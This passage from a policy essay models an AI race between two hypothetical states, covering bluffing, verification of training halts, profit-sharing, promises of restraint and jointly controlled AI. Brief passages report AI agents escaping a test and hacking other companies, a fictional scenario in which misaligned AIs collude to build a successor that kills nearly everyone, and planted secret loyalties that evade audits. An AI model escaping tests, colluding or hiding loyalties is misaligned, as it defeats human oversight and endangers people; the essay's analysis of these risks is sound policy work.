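This makes public statements poor evidence of enmity. Suppose that 5% of leaders really would prefer extinction to a rival's victory, and that all of them say so. If 40% of the other leaders say it too, as a bluff, then a leader who says it has only a 12% chance of meaning it. If just 5% of the others were bluffing, the chance would be 51%. Such statements are therefore weakest as evidence when leaders have the most to gain from bluffing, as they do in a crisis. A leader who does prefer extinction might also keep quiet to avoid alarming voters and allies.

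When Mao spoke in 1957 about surviving a nuclear war, China had no nuclear weapons of its own, so he had good reason to seem impossible to frighten. Castro's letter to Khrushchev deserves more weight as evidence of his actual views, because he wrote it privately to an ally and could not have meant it to scare the Americans. But he was still trying to stiffen Khrushchev's resolve.

Conduct is more informative when faking it would hurt the actor's own interests. Arden would give Borea safety research without getting anything in return only if its enmity were below 1, so after such a gift Borea can be fairly sure that Arden was bluffing when it said it preferred extinction.

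### How a bluff becomes policy

For the same reason, Arden must withhold the research if it wants to keep up the bluff. Suppose sharing it would raise Borea's chance of succeeding safely from 80% to 90%. At an enmity of 0.6, withholding it lowers Arden's expected payoff by 0.04 if Borea carries on, and doubles the chance that Borea's project kills everyone. Arden then acts as a state that preferred extinction would, although nobody in its government prefers extinction.

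Arden may also bind itself to the threat, as the buyer did with the bet. It could give local commanders authority to attack, or make such a public promise to its voters that no leader could back down and stay in office. In the earlier example, Arden gains 0.18 from binding itself if Borea gives way and loses about 0.18 if Borea carries on, so it needs a slightly better than even chance of success to come out ahead. If Borea misses the signal or has bound itself too, Arden's commanders will carry out an attack that its leaders never wanted.

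President Nixon tried a version of this. He told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping that the Soviet Union would notice and press Hanoi to settle. The alert had no visible effect on the negotiations, and the war went on for years. The officers who carried out the alert did not know what it was for, so they could not judge which actions might go too far.

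A bluff can also outlast the people who knew it was one. Officials write plans to match the public position, and people who sincerely hold that position are more likely to want the jobs. A new president may inherit the speeches, the plans and the staff without learning that the policy began as a bluff. Meanwhile, Borea has been preparing for an enemy that claims to prefer extinction, and those preparations give Arden's new leaders real reason to fear Borea.

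## Verifying that a rival has stopped or slowed

If Arden's government thinks defeat is worse than death, it should want a mutual halt more than most governments would, but it also has the most to lose if Borea signs one and carries on in secret. It can still accept verification that is far from perfect, because Borea might also win the race that would follow if Arden refused to sign.

### How much cheating to accept

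Let *x* be the chance that Borea secretly breaks the halt, escapes detection and finishes its AI as if it were alone. Arden then gets what it would have got by yielding, *q*(1 − *e*). Otherwise the halt holds and is worth *h*. If *R* is the value of racing, Arden should prefer the halt as long as *x* is at most

(*h* − *R*)/(*h* − *q*(1 − *e*)).

Suppose the halt is worth 0.5 to Arden, a race between equals carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, and Borea has an 80% chance of succeeding safely if it works alone. At an enmity of 1.5, racing is worth 0.15 to Arden, and Borea getting away with cheating is worth −0.4. Arden should therefore choose the halt unless Borea has more than a 39% chance of getting away with cheating.

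The limit is still 38% at an enmity of 3, because greater enmity makes both being cheated and racing worse for Arden. Borea has a 30% chance of finishing first with an AI that works if they race, compared with 80% if it cheats successfully. Arden should therefore accept any *x* up to 30/80, or 37.5%, however much it dreads that AI. At an enmity of 1.5, Arden should accept a 28% chance of successful cheating even if racing carried no risk of catastrophe.

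These chances cover the whole halt, so 39% over ten years means a little under 5% a year. Arden should also be stricter if the halt is worth less. If *h* were 0.3, the limit at an enmity of 1.5 would fall to 21%.

### The temptation to cheat

Arden might be tempted to cheat as well. If it cheats and escapes detection, it has an 80% chance of getting its own working AI, which is worth 0.8 on average. Suppose that if inspectors catch it, the race starts again. Arden should then stay honest as long as its chance of escaping detection is at most

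(*h* − *R*)/(*q* − *R*).

| Enmity (*e*) | Highest chance of successful cheating by Borea that Arden should accept | Highest chance of escaping detection at which Arden should stay honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 14% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 54% |
| 3 | 38% | 73% |

At an enmity of 0.5, the temptation to cheat sets the stricter limit, and inspectors have to catch at least 86% of attempts. Above 1, the fear of being cheated sets the stricter limit. Very hostile states are less tempted to cheat because getting caught would restart a race they dread. The two limits meet at an enmity of 1 only because of the numbers in this example. If the halt were worth 0.7, they would meet at 0.6.

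Two bitter enemies could therefore maintain a halt with inspectors who catch about three cheats in five. But if Arden's enmity is 1.5 and Borea's is only 0.5, those inspectors won't deter Borea from cheating, so Arden has to judge how likely Borea is to cheat. If inspectors catch half of all attempts and each catch restarts the race, Arden should agree to the halt only if it thinks the chance that Borea will try to cheat is below 56%.

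Inspectors can also accuse an honest state by mistake. If Arden's enmity is 1.5 and there is a 20% chance that a false alarm ends the halt, the halt's value to Arden falls from 0.5 to 0.43. Arden's limit for cheating by Borea falls from 39% to 34%, and its limit for staying honest falls from 54% to 43%.

### Leaders and laggards want different things

So far we have assumed that Arden and Borea are evenly matched. If Arden has an enmity of 1.5 and a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth 0.51 to it, so it slightly prefers racing even to a halt that nobody could break. If its chance of winning is only 10%, racing is worth −0.21, and Arden strongly prefers the halt. It should accept a halt even if Borea had a 79% chance of cheating successfully.

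The leader should sign an agreement only if it thinks the race carries more than a 41% risk of catastrophe. At 45%, it should sign only if the laggard has less than a 4% chance of getting away with cheating. If the leader thinks the risk is slightly below 41%, better evidence about the danger could persuade it to sign, but better inspections can't.

### What inspectors could check

Building a leading AI takes far more hardware than an ordinary business owns. A few firms design most of the specialised chips, and a few factories make them. Two states that wanted a halt could register each chip at the factory, record its buyer, and send inspectors to check the chips in data centres against the register.

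A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted computer sends it a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. But a register would still miss chips bought before it began and chips made in undeclared factories.

Large data centres are hard to hide. A hundred thousand modern AI chips and their cooling need more than 100 megawatts of power, and satellite images can show the buildings, the power lines and the waste heat, but not what the computers are doing. A rival could also hide training by spreading it over many small sites, although this makes it slower and more difficult.

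If a halt shut down every large computer, inspectors would need to confirm little more than that the computers were off. Neither side is likely to agree to that, because its economy and armed forces use those computers. If the halt allows existing AI to keep running, or the two sides only slow down, inspectors have to find out what the computers are running.

For a declared training run, the developer could save regular snapshots of the model and the data used between them. It would give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each snapshot, a short code that doesn't reveal the file but no longer matches if anyone alters it. Inspectors would later pick stretches of the training at random and repeat them on a computer that both sides trust. If the result doesn't match the next snapshot, the developer's account is false. When 5% of the stretches are false, checking 50 at random gives a 92%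 chance of finding at least one false stretch. This method can't detect undeclared runs, and determining a finished AI's goals is an even harder problem.

Spies, inspectors who interview staff, and whistleblowers might find an undeclared run. If each person on a secret project has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, a project with 300 people has a 78% chance of exposure, but one with 30 people has only a 14% chance. As AI takes over more of the research, secret projects need fewer people and become harder to detect this way.

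People may also be much less likely to talk than this example assumes. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspections, so a leak was almost the only way to expose the programme.

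### What is ready

Research on verifying AI agreements began only about a month before GPT-3's release in 2020, according to amodo's post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The post argues that verification technology could let the United States and China both slow down without naively trusting each other.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) analysed several possible agreements and ways to verify them in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They chose pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics to make their conclusions more robust. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

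In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker (2025) sets out six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Some of this technology has not yet been built or stress-tested. Baker concludes that states can't confidently verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI until research makes significant progress.

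States can already use satellites, spies and inspectors. They could start a chip register quickly if the manufacturers cooperated, though tracing the chips already in use would take longer. Engineers would have to build monitoring devices, and experts would have to test them by trying to break them. New security features inside chips would probably take longest, because a new chip takes years to design and data centres keep using the old ones. An agreement in the next year or two would therefore have to rely mostly on satellites, spies and inspectors.

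Several weak checks can be enough together. If six independent checks each catch 15% of cheating attempts, an attempt has a 38% chance of getting past all six, which is just within the limit if Arden's enmity is 1.5. If each check catches 28%, the chance falls to 14%, about the limit if Arden's enmity is 0.5.

But the checks may not be independent. A hidden data centre full of unregistered chips would evade all three hardware methods. The other three methods, each with a 15% chance of detecting it, would all miss it 61% of the time. Finding undeclared chips is therefore probably more urgent than perfecting the devices that monitor declared ones.

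Maintaining a halt also requires checking less than some researchers hope to verify. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which wants verification to cover how developers train a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. For a halt, Arden mainly needs to know that Borea isn't training or improving an AI beyond the agreed limit.

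### Why states refuse inspections

Arden may not want Borea's inspectors in its data centres even if it is honouring the halt. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that the difficulty of doing both is the main reason arms control is so rare. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even after Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons, partly because he feared that they would expose his own security arrangements.

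Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this argument to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Inspectors could visit nuclear power stations without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. But AI is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces, and its civilian and military uses look almost the same. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. To check an AI model, inspectors might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how the state uses it. Vaynman and Volpe think proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency are fundamentally flawed.

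This objection is strongest against a treaty that bans military AI but permits civilian AI, because inspectors would have to tell the two apart. They wouldn't have to under a halt on all very large training runs. Inspectors would still visit buildings full of secrets, but counting chips and measuring power reveals far less than reading code.

Vaynman and Volpe also claim that "the security costs of transparency inevitably outweigh the benefits" of restraint. "Inevitably" is too strong, because the benefits depend on enmity. In the example above, when Arden's enmity is 0.5, a halt that nobody breaks is worth 0.05 more to Arden than racing. At an enmity of 1.5 it is worth 0.35 more, so Arden should be willing to give up secrets worth seven times as much.

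However, Borea has more to fear from letting that Arden in, because a list of Borea's data centres would help it choose targets for an attack. Borea could protect itself by hiding or scattering its computers, but that would make the halt harder to verify. In the same collection, Mueller warns that a state can't maximise both its protection against attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rival.

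Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for instance with digital watermarks or separate hardware. They note that in the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed space rockets and nuclear missiles in the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were above ground, so anyone could tell them apart. A cartel might make later agreements on particular weapons possible, but it would do little to verify a halt, because a civilian company could build a superintelligence without breaking any of the cartel's rules.

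### Less hardware and less time

Counting chips works only while a dangerous AI needs a lot of them. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Suppose a treaty lets each side keep a tenth of the computing power that a superintelligence would need today. If the trend continued, that tenth would be enough for a superintelligence in a little over two years. A halt would slow the trend if it also covered research on algorithms, but a few people with modest computers can do some of that research, and inspectors would struggle to find them. Arden and Borea would have to keep lowering the cap, renegotiating the treaty every year or so.

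How long a secret project takes matters just as much. If Borea needs a year to finish its AI, inspectors with an 8% chance of finding the project each month are good enough for an Arden with an enmity of 1.5. If Borea needs three months, the inspectors need a 27% chance each month, and if it needs one month, 61%. They also have to find the project early enough for Arden to respond. The AI that already exists when a halt begins could speed up secret research, so a later halt would need better inspectors.

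Borea could also respect the halt for years, then expel the inspectors and restart openly. Arden would know at once, but it would lose ground if it had let its own researchers and computers go. It can guard against this by keeping them ready, but Borea may see that as a sign that Arden plans to restart first. If the halt did break down, each side would at least know from the inspections how strong the other was. In the Armstrong model, this makes a race between bitter enemies slightly safer than if each side knew only its own strength.

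### What the proposals of 2026 would check

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories say that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

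The statement calls for tools that rival governments could rely on, though it would not verify anything by itself. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman paused OpenAI's own model training after the incident and later said that the industry might have to pace itself.

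*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station inside banks, and calls placing them there the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its competitors. The last of Amodei's three steps is coordination with authoritarian governments, and he warns that compliance would be hard to verify.

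Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for American legislation. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and the pace of the field as a whole. He proposes that companies be legally required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. For now, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*.

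An embedded evaluator could verify such a wait, which satellites couldn't detect. But the evaluators would be working for the American public and the other companies, and Beijing has little reason to trust an American organisation inside an American company. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wants to keep restricting chip exports to China. Those restrictions may preserve the American lead, but they give China a reason to make more of its own chips, which a shared register would then have to cover.

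The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September lets a rival verify even less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering giving them legal force. The audits could show directors, and perhaps officials in Washington, whether a company follows its own safety rules, but a company could pass every audit while racing as fast as those rules allow.

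The United States and China agreed that same month to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". Before a summit planned for Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. According to a report of his speech, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A leader with a good chance of winning would reason the same way in the calculation above.

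The talks involve no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), so neither side has anything to verify yet. The incident channel could still stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* notes that the public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

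Each government would also decide for itself what to report. News of an accident leads a rival to speed up only if the rival's enmity is below 1, so governments may have more reason to report accidents honestly to their worst enemies than to ordinary competitors.

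## Promises to share power, benefits and values

A halt can end, and Arden would then be back in the race with the same fear of losing. A promise about what the winner will do can reduce that fear. If Borea can convince Arden that defeat would be bearable, Arden's enmity falls below 1 and it no longer prefers extinction to defeat.

### How believable a promise has to be

Suppose Arden values domination by Borea at −0.5, so its enmity is 1.5. Borea promises that if it wins, Arden will keep its own government and get a share of the new wealth, an outcome Arden values at 0.4. If *b* is the chance that Borea breaks the promise, Borea's victory is worth

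0.4(1 − *b*) − 0.5*b* = 0.4 − 0.9*b*

to Arden. This is positive as long as *b* is below about 44%. Arden can therefore think Borea only slightly more likely to keep its word than to break it, and still prefer defeat to extinction. The limit depends on how good the promised outcome is and how bad domination would be.

| Value of the promised outcome | Highest chance of breach if domination is worth −0.5 | If it is worth −3 | If it is worth −9 |
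|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 44% | 12% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 19% | 7% |

Ruling out the worst treatment can help more than promising a better outcome. If domination is worth −3, increasing the value of the promised outcome from 0.4 to 0.7 raises the limit from 12% to 19%. If Borea could instead guarantee that even a broken promise would not lead to torture, domination might be worth −0.5, and the limit would be 44% with the promised outcome still at 0.4.

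Racing can still be rational when enmity is below 1. If there is a 20% chance that Borea breaks its promise, Borea's victory is worth 0.22 to Arden. If Borea alone has an 80% chance of succeeding safely, an evenly matched Arden should still race rather than yield at any risk up to 71%. But the threat of retaliation can deter Arden again, and Arden now wants Borea's AI to be safe.

Both sides can make the promise. Suppose keeping it lowers the winner's payoff by 0.1 and raises the loser's from −0.5 to 0.4. If the race ends safely, a state with a chance *p* of winning gains an average of 0.9(1 − *p*) − 0.1*p* = 0.9 − *p* from the deal. Each side should want the deal unless it is more than 90% sure of winning. This is a reason to sign early, while the result is still in doubt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible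 only if people work on them before AI begins to accelerate research dramatically.

### Sharing the money

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a commitment by AI companies to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a clause to the Armstrong race. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize, provided that every competitor has signed. Each firm values the donated money at 1 − *w*, where *w* works like enmity but applies to the good causes instead of a rival. The firms then behave as if their enmity were

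*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*).

If enmity is 0.9, *w* is 0.2 and the firms pledge half the prize, they behave as if enmity were 0.5. When capabilities are public and the leader is 0.3 ahead, the pledge raises the leader's safety level from 0.33 to 0.6. The published model only covers enmity up to 1, but the formula also works for higher values. With the same *w*, a pledge of 39% brings an enmity of 1.5 below 1, and getting an enmity of 3 down to 1 takes a pledge of about 71%.

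Firms stand to gain most from the clause when the race is most dangerous. If two firms pledge the whole prize, neither has a reason to cut corners, and each gets whatever the good causes are worth to it. When capabilities are public, μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, pledging is better than racing only if each firm values the causes at more than 0.44. That threshold falls to 0.17 at an enmity of 1 and 0.08 at 1.5.

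The winner might refuse to pay. According to the paper, firms rarely want to leave the clause once they learn who is ahead, but this result applies only to the period before one of them wins. A firm with a large enough windfall might be able to disrupt any legal case against it.

Tan would share the prize with the runner-up. In Tan's model, the suicide region, where states deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it, closes when the follower's share reaches

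(1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*).

With the earlier values (a deployment cost *I* of 1, a 50% chance π that the AI is aligned and a disaster *D* of 10), the share has to be 5/11, or about 45%. At that share, the preemption threshold rises from 2 to 22. The survival threshold is also 22, so a state has no reason to deploy at an expected loss, whatever the size of the prize. If the disaster is ten times as large, the share has to be 49.5%.

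Even a nearly equal split does little for a state that fears subjection. If defeat also brings a domination loss *K*, the advantage of leading over following is

(1 − 2*S*)π*V* + π*K* − *I*,

where *V* is the prize and *S* the follower's share. An equal split makes the first term zero, but any *K* above 2 is still enough to make Arden deploy first, as before. With a prize of 8 and a domination loss of 10, the leader would have to hand over the entire prize to remove that incentive.

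The windfall formula hides this problem because it assumes that everything the winner gains can be divided. Giving away 39% of the profits doesn't make Borea's army 39% less able to conquer Arden. A rich Arden that couldn't defend itself would also depend on Borea's goodwill for the next payment. Arden would be safer with a share of the computing power, which it could use to protect itself.

Money may still help with a side effect of inspections. Tan expects inspections to calm a race early on, when each side can see that the other is far from finished. Near the end, however, a laggard that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe AI. A guaranteed share of the prize gives the laggard some reason to wait, though a laggard that fears conquest will want more than money.

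### Promising not to conquer

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI let it do so easily. In their model, one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and only that state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack before the advantage arrives. The rival thinks conquest would be worse than a preventive war. If that war would kill everyone, this preference amounts to an enmity above 1.

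A state can tie its hands by making a promise that it would lose something by breaking, such as a public pledge that puts its reputation at risk. This works if an aggressive state would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain from conquest. Aggressive and non-aggressive states would then make the same pledge and keep it, so the pledge doesn't show which kind of state Borea is.

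Patell and Guest doubt that reputation is enough to make a winner keep its promise. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries couldn't punish a state that had become too powerful for them. But even though the gains from conquest could look enormous, the penalty only has to offset what conquest adds to a victory that is already enormous. If Borea values total control at 1 and a victory with its promise intact at 0.9, a penalty worth 0.1 is enough to deter it. The penalty would have to be much larger for a ruler who loves power for its own sake, or who fears that a free Arden will catch up.

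Borea could also try to show that it is serious about its promise by spending money, either now (sunk costs) or later (installment costs), that it must pay whatever it does. Neither works in the model. An aggressive Borea has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack before its AI is ready, so it would pay just as willingly. The spending also gives Borea no reason to hold back afterwards.

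Reducible costs, which Borea pays up front and gets back only by keeping its word, are more promising. Patell and Guest suggest an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would forfeit if it attacked. If the third party returned it on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to attack. They therefore suggest keeping American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely for as long as they liked, but the host could seize or destroy them after an attack.

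Nobody knows how large the deposit should be. In a related proposal by Tan, a developer posts collateral and loses it for deploying an AI without a safety certificate. The collateral would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to align a private developer's decision with society's interests, which Tan accepts is impossible for global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help. But a state strong enough to conquer its rival might also be strong enough to take its chips back by force, unless the host destroyed them quickly.

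### When power and intentions change

AI makes every one of these promises harder to believe because it could change how powerful the winner is. A deposit that looks huge today might be trivial to a state whose economy has grown a hundredfold. Borea's intentions may also change after an election or a change of leader, and even the same leader may become more ambitious after discovering that nobody can resist.

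Patell and Guest calculate how much doubt about the future a rival can tolerate. If *p* is the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, the rival should hold back from attacking only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*,

where *c* is what it would lose from a preventive war and *V* is what it would lose from conquest, both compared with peace. In the example above, peace is worth 0.4 to Arden, general destruction 0 and domination −0.5. *c* is therefore 0.4 and *V* is 0.9, which gives the same limit of 44%.

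That limit assumes that an attack would destroy everyone. Suppose instead that Arden's attack has a 50% chance of stopping Borea's project and a 20% chance of escalating until it destroys everyone, and that Borea withdraws its promise if the attack fails. If a world without AI is worth 0.5 to Arden and Borea has an 80% chance of succeeding safely if left alone, Arden should hold back only if the chance that Borea breaks its promise is at most 39%. If the attack has a 90% chance of success and a 5% chance of escalating, Arden should attack even if the promise is unbreakable, because it prefers a world without AI to the one Borea has promised.

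The formula overstates the risk of broken promises because it treats every state that turns aggressive as certain to break its promise. A large enough penalty would restrain aggressive leaders too, so a change of intentions would matter only if the new leaders valued conquest enough to accept the penalty.

The strongest kind of promise in the paper is a foreclosure guarantee, which makes conquest impossible. Borea might build AI that lacks the abilities that conquest requires, or that refuses to help with it no matter who asks. Patell and Guest see several problems. Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and Arden couldn't easily confirm that Borea had no secret AI without the restriction. Research that looks harmless could still produce weapons. An AI that refused to help with conquest might still help build a successor that would assist with it, unless it also refused to build any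 successor without the same restriction.

They also discuss "active shields", an idea from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. These are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such shields would reassure Arden only if they made up most of Borea's arsenal and neither side could fool their sensors. It may be easier to build a missile that disables itself over Arden's territory, since it only has to detect its own location.

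A system could also automatically shut down some of Borea's military computers if Borea strikes first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm in the shutdown system could leave an honest state defenceless.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today. In the near term, it could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI should behave. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint and require presidents to consult Congress before a first strike. It could also stop the Pentagon from limiting what Congress learns about secret AI weapons. Regular diplomacy would help rivals notice whether American intentions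 were changing. No single measure would be enough, but several together might be. However, new rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close.

These modest steps may be more useful than they look, because a rival is rarely certain that it faces conquest. Suppose domination is worth −3 to Arden, so Arden can tolerate at most a 12% chance of it. Arden thinks there is a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 70% chance that Borea will get one if it is. Borea then only has to convince Arden that there is less than a 24% chance it would use the advantage for conquest. The promise also only has to hold until Arden catches up or finds another way to defend itself.

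### Sharing control

Arden wouldn't have to trust Borea's restraint if Borea never had sole control. The two states could build one AI together, in data centres that both guard, and require both governments to approve its most important actions. Each state could then veto any use of the AI against itself.

Suppose this joint project is worth 0.7 to each side if it works as agreed, and each side has a chance *z* of seizing it. At an enmity of 1.5, the project is worth 0.7(1 − 2*z*) + *z* − 0.5*z* to each, or 0.7 − 0.9*z*. If it carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, it is better than a halt worth 0.5 as long as *z* is below 16%. It is better than an even race with a 40% risk of catastrophe even if one side is certain to seize it, because the risk of catastrophe is so much lower.

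Guards and vetoes may not be enough to keep *z* low. A staff member could copy the AI's files and take them home, although the thief's government would still need large computers to make full use of them. Chips outside the project would therefore still need to be monitored. The project could also deadlock, since two hostile governments might disagree about nearly everything.

States would also have to get through the period before joint control takes effect. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over dangerous nuclear work, but it wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each country thought the other's timetable would leave it exposed, and the plan failed. A country with the leading AI would have the same reason to delay handing it over.

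MacAskill suggests a looser arrangement that would distribute data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keep advanced AI available to many parties. This could stop any one government or company from gaining complete control. But it would do little to reassure Beijing, which might see a group of democracies as a single opponent.

### Building both sides' aims into the AI

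Arden and Borea might find it easier to agree once on what the AI should do than to negotiate over every command. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) explains how two people with different moral views can make a deal that both consider an improvement. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights campaign, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control campaign. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. Much of the effort in an AI race cancels out in the same way.

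Such trades are most valuable when the two sides care about different things. Suppose Arden mainly wants to govern itself and Borea mainly wants to expand into space. An AI that protected Arden's independence and gave Borea most of the resources of space might be worth 0.8 to each. At an enmity of 1.5, even a perfectly safe race between equals is worth only 0.25 to each.

If no single plan is good enough for both sides, Ord suggests drawing lots between two plans or adding a side payment. Drawing lots is a poor choice for bitter enemies, because a fair draw between Arden's AI and Borea's is worth the same as a safe race between equals. At an enmity above 2, Arden would prefer extinction to the draw. A compromise that mistreats nobody avoids this problem.

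Each side's bargaining power depends on how well it would do without a compromise. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose an AI that mistreats nobody lets Arden and Borea divide a total value of 1. If they are evenly matched, Nash's rule gives each of them half. If Arden has a 90% chance of winning a race with a 40% risk of catastrophe, and both have an enmity of 1.5, racing is worth 0.51 to Arden and −0.21 to Borea. Nash's rule then gives Arden 0.86 and Borea 0.14, which is still better for Borea than extinction.

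The two sides could also limit their agreement to what AI must never do. Each side's AI would serve its own government but refuse to help kill, torture or rule the other side's people. Arden and Borea wouldn't have to settle any disagreement about religion or politics, and a short list of prohibitions would be easier to test than a complete set of values.

Ord identifies two kinds of trust that a moral trade needs. Each party must believe that the other is keeping the bargain, and also that the other wouldn't have acted that way without it. The second kind matters less here, because if Arden pays Borea not to conquer it and Borea never meant to, Arden has wasted some money but remains independent.

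The fictional scenario *AI 2027* shows how the first kind of trust could fail. In one of its endings, the United States and China agree to replace their superintelligent AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. The two old AIs design it together, and both countries make the replacement under international monitoring. But both old AIs are misaligned and have made a compromise between their own goals, and Consensus-1 later kills nearly everyone. The inspectors can see that the old AIs are gone, but they have relied on those AIs to design the replacement.

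A treaty AI could instead enforce a fixed division of resources. A reader's comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a later scenario, describes a version of Consensus-1 that limits one AI to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%, with the rest going to people and companies through markets. Inspectors could check who was using which resources more easily than whether everyone was flourishing, but they would still need to know that the enforcer had no other aims.

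### Checking an AI's goals

Before relying on such an AI, Arden would need to know that the AI's developers had trained it on the agreed goals, that it would keep following them, and that nobody had given it a hidden loyalty to Borea. Inspectors could compare saved training records with the agreement to help check the first point. But those records show what the developers tried to teach the AI, and it may have learned something else.

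It is harder to check whether the goals will last. Patell and Guest point out that existing training methods sometimes fail, and that anyone with a model's files can cheaply remove its refusals. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that the AI in use was the one they had examined, and do so again for every successor. They also cannot test how a superintelligence will behave once nobody can stop it.

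Hidden loyalties are particularly hard for outsiders to detect. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that outside testing mostly missed a planted loyalty, while inspecting the training data revealed it. Suppose Arden sees a 30% chance that Borea has planted one. If inspectors would miss it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 28%. Inspectors would have to catch at least 69% of hidden loyalties to bring the chance below 12%, the most Arden can tolerate when domination is worth −3.

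Arden would therefore want Borea's training data, which Borea has good reason to keep secret. Joint development would avoid this problem, since both sides would have the data from the start.

A promise to give the AI permanent goals would be the most reassuring, because Borea's next leader couldn't change them, but any mistake in those goals would also be permanent. Patell and Guest note that the ability to change an AI's goals is an important protection against accidents, and that the same technology could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones. A compromise is to allow changes only if both governments agree.

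### What a spiteful rival would accept

A promise has to address the reason Arden fears defeat. Money may satisfy a government that fears poverty, but one that fears conquest needs some restraint on Borea or a veto of its own. People who fear for their religion or way of life need limits on what the AI may do to them.

A spiteful actor is much harder to satisfy than a frightened one. Suppose Arden subtracts half of Borea's payoff from its own. Borea promises to share enough that it keeps 0.7 and Arden's people get 0.4. If Borea keeps the promise, the outcome is worth 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05 to Arden. If Borea breaks it, Borea gets 1 and Arden's people get −0.5, which is worth −1 to Arden. Arden then prefers defeat to extinction only if the chance of breach is below about 5%, compared with 44% for a frightened Arden facing the same payoffs.

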